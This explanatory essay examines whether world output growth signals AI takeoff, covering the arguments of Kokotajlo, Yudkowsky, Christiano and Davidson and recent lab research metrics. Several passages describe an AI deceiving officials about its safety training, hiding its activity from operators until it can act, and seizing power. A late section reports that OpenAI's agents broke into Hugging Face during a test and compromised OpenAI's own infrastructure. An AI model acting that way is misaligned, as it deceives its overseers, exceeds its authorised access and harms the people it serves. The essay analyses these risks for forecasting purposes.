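World output is growing by about 3% a year, while AI's abilities and spending on AI are growing far faster. If takeoff means faster growth in output, it has not begun. But some of the people most worried about AI never accepted that definition. They think output could stay on its old trend until it is too late to change what happens. If they are right, normal growth figures offer little reassurance.

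### The point of no return

In December 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published the fullest criticism, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo 2020). He argues that people planning for AI should care about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. This could be the day a developer deploys a dangerous system or finishes training it, or it could come years earlier. He expects planners to lose influence gradually rather than on a single day.

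Faster growth and the loss of control would both be effects of AI. Each requires certain AI abilities and would follow them after some delay. World output is a good warning sign only if the two sets of abilities arrive together and the two delays are similar, and Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect that. He compares forecasting AI from output to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

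He gives several reasons why the loss of control might come first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to control a political faction. New products also take time to test and manufacture, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Instead of seizing power, an AI with harmful aims might only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked, and many respected people would already be telling them so. Rival powers might also keep their best AI off the market, so it would add little to output.

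Kokotajlo does not claim that this order is certain. The point of no return could come years after growth speeds up. He also describes two futures in which the speed of takeoff and the pattern of growth come apart:

- New technology takes years to spread, but a deceptive AI needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. Weaker AI has already made fortunes and alarmed everybody, so people had plenty of warning. They still lose control while growth is at 3%, and it later jumps to 300% without stopping at 30%.
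- A government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It quickly outwits its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy at once. Output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so Christiano's test classes the takeoff as slow.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, and he thinks it was already fairly clear who would dominate the world. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850, and in Roodman's series the earlier increase was too small for anyone alive at the time to notice. The example shows that power can shift without a visible change in output, but Kokotajlo warns against relying on it and says he takes Christiano's objection to it seriously.

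He would instead call a takeoff slow if the period before the point of no return had five features: smaller failures that people could learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread alarm, progress spread over many projects, and a world already changing in strange ways. This definition is closer to what people need to know than a growth rate is. But he concedes that it has no precise test, and two observers could easily disagree about whether a given year qualified.

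### Why AI might stay out of the economy

Yudkowsky expected that output would not reflect the danger because he thought modern economies block most improvements. In his September 2021 exchange with Christiano, he argued that the main obstacle is often getting permission. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. He said builders know how to build more houses, but the law stops them. He also imagined a company with the technology for a true self-driving car, in a scenario where the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved it.

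He argued that in such an economy, only inventions clever enough to get around the rules have a large effect. World output is also the sum of a vast number of connected activities, so even a large improvement in one of them barely changes the total. Yudkowsky therefore expected output to stay on trend until an AI no longer needed the human economy. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests a new term for a world with very strong AI tools that do not make everyone rich.

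Yudkowsky also thought that gradual improvement could cause sudden changes in behaviour. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait, because its operators would catch it, but it has a reason to act once it can hide everything.

### The case for output

Christiano replied that explosive growth would start with factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and power lines, not with housing or health care. Some countries might refuse to build these things, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. In a follow-up conversation, Cotra added that regulators pay little attention to chip design or logistics, and that Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips.

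His main argument was that the pursuit of profit should raise growth before any AI could take over the world. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over, then six months earlier, half that amount should have bought an AI that could transform the world and earn enormous profits for those six months. Somebody would have made that investment. Yudkowsky answered that a superhuman translator might well earn a fortune for six months without coming close to doubling the world economy.

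Kokotajlo later reported another argument from a conversation with Christiano, who expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy them and raise growth months or years before much better versions existed. Kokotajlo found the argument helpful but did not change his mind.

Output has practical advantages besides allowing comparisons with past growth. Governments publish it, and an AI company cannot improve the figure by choosing a favourable test. It covers the whole economy, so forecasters cannot pick one industry whose growth fits their forecast. But that breadth also makes it slow to react. It can also miss part of AI's value because, as Yudkowsky noted, competing companies may earn far less than their customers gain.

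### Predictions and bets

Christiano and Yudkowsky's clearest disagreement about output was whether it would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve but did not rule it out, and if AI was clearly the cause, he would count it as a sign that Christiano was right. They never settled the terms of a bet on the question, which had the obvious flaw that Yudkowsky could not win until the world ended, while Christiano could win in any year.

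In the comments under their published exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano estimated the chance that by the end of 2025 an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, while Christiano first said less than 4%, then about 8%. Yudkowsky suggested treating early success at the Olympiad as evidence for his own view, and large increases in output as evidence for Christiano's.

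In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard, each solving five of the six problems. Both men had thought this unlikely, but the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two (0.16 / 0.08), which is modest evidence. Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by then, and neither system solved it. He had also said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic effect, so the result is better evidence about how fast AI improves than about world output.

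A more useful test is how large the AI industry becomes. Christiano expected chips, software and the research behind them to make up 10 to 20% of world output by the time AI took over the work of improving AI. In a fast takeoff, he thought AI companies would probably still be only about 1% of the economy. Yudkowsky also cared about this share. He said that if computing grew from 2.5% of world output to four times that size, it would start to look like part of an intelligence explosion, even though total output would rise by only 7.5%.

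Christiano accepted that world output could fail to provide a warning of takeoff. In the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible, which he considered unlikely but coherent, AI takes over AI research before it has had any effect on the physical economy. AI's output, which had been doubling every year, then doubles in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks, and so on, with all of these doublings fitting into a single year.

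### Measuring tasks instead

In 2023, Davidson avoided part of this dispute by defining takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably hand the task to AI after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. A ban on AI doctors would therefore hold back output but would not delay takeoff by this measure.

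On its page for the report, Open Philanthropy contrasts this with Bostrom's definition, which starts at human-level AI. Davidson thought people disagreed more about the period before that, when AI is still less capable than humans but already has a huge impact.

Davidson's model has two parts. The first estimates how much "effective compute" it takes to train each level of AI, meaning computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much as AI able to do 20% of them. The second part is a semi-endogenous growth model that simulates how quickly developers reach each level as they spend more on training and research improves chips and algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up that research and raises output, which pays for more research.

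The model's median estimate was three years. A 10,000-fold increase is about 13 doublings, so effective compute would have to double every 2.7 months on average. The result depends heavily on the estimated size of the gap. At the same pace, a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half, and a million-fold gap would take four and a half years.

Davidson's measure in *Takeoff speeds report* is also hard to track, because it depends on the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do, which nobody publishes. Kokotajlo's worry could apply to it too, since people might lose control when AI could do only 60% of those tasks.

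Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research group whose work in 2025 and 2026 distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or runs the factories and robots that build more chips and robots. The software loop needs no new factories, so it could run for some time inside existing data centres with little effect on output. New chip designs have to wait for manufacturers to make them. Only the third, industrial loop has to show up in output as it happens, so output is a good measure of that loop but a poor measure of the software loop.

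### What laboratories now measure

In 2021, Christiano proposed watching for when AI doubled the pace of progress across the whole field of AI research, after accounting for every bottleneck. Yudkowsky asked what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of that progress. AI companies have since begun to publish partial answers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday. Before June, the ratio had been below one. OpenAI also said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

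A sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

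These numbers are much closer to Davidson's feedback loop than output is, but they do not measure the speed of research. Suppose that all AI research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, that it was limited only by human time, and that checking the agents' work took no time. Removing 46% of the human work would then make research about 1.85 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.46)). The real gain is probably smaller. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures because the work that agents cannot do will limit it, and computing power may too. Agents still do very little high-level planning.

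The measures also lack the advantages of output. OpenAI chooses what to publish, and in the September report it used an AI classifier to judge success. It warned in November that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% is not purely an improvement in ability. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track such progress publicly, but this would help only if they all measured it the same way.

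### The record up to December 2026

Christiano was right that AI would be worth a great deal before it could do everything. In 2021 he described a future AI industry spending trillions of dollars and probably earning trillions, which Yudkowsky said his own model more or less prohibited. The industry is not yet that large, but the largest technology firms already invest hundreds of billions a year. Revenue has grown faster than Christiano guessed. He thought Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would bring its revenue to at most about $320 million by 2026. Anthropic alone now takes in $17 billion a quarter, though not all of it from coding.

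Yudkowsky can point out that none of this has visibly raised the growth of world output. AI has also advanced quickly in software, which needs few permits, and he had named coding tools as an area where he would bet on a sudden jump in income. But slow adoption by ordinary firms would produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not show that regulation is the cause.

Events have also supported part of Kokotajlo's argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI then discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. AI had evidently become capable of serious attacks while world growth was still about 3%. But people noticed and could respond, so this was a smaller failure of the kind Kokotajlo associates with a slow takeoff, not a point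 of no return.

Ordinary growth does not yet refute Christiano, who expected it to continue until a few years before the most capable AI. How long it can continue without refuting him depends on when that AI arrives. Suppose OpenAI meets its target of March 2028 and the first one-year doubling of world output begins in January 2031. A four-year doubling would have to begin by January 2027 to finish before then. Growth of 8%, 15%, 22% and 32% in successive years would just double output. If output grows only about 3% in 2027, it would have to grow by an average of about 25% a year over the next three years for takeoff to count as slow on that timetable.
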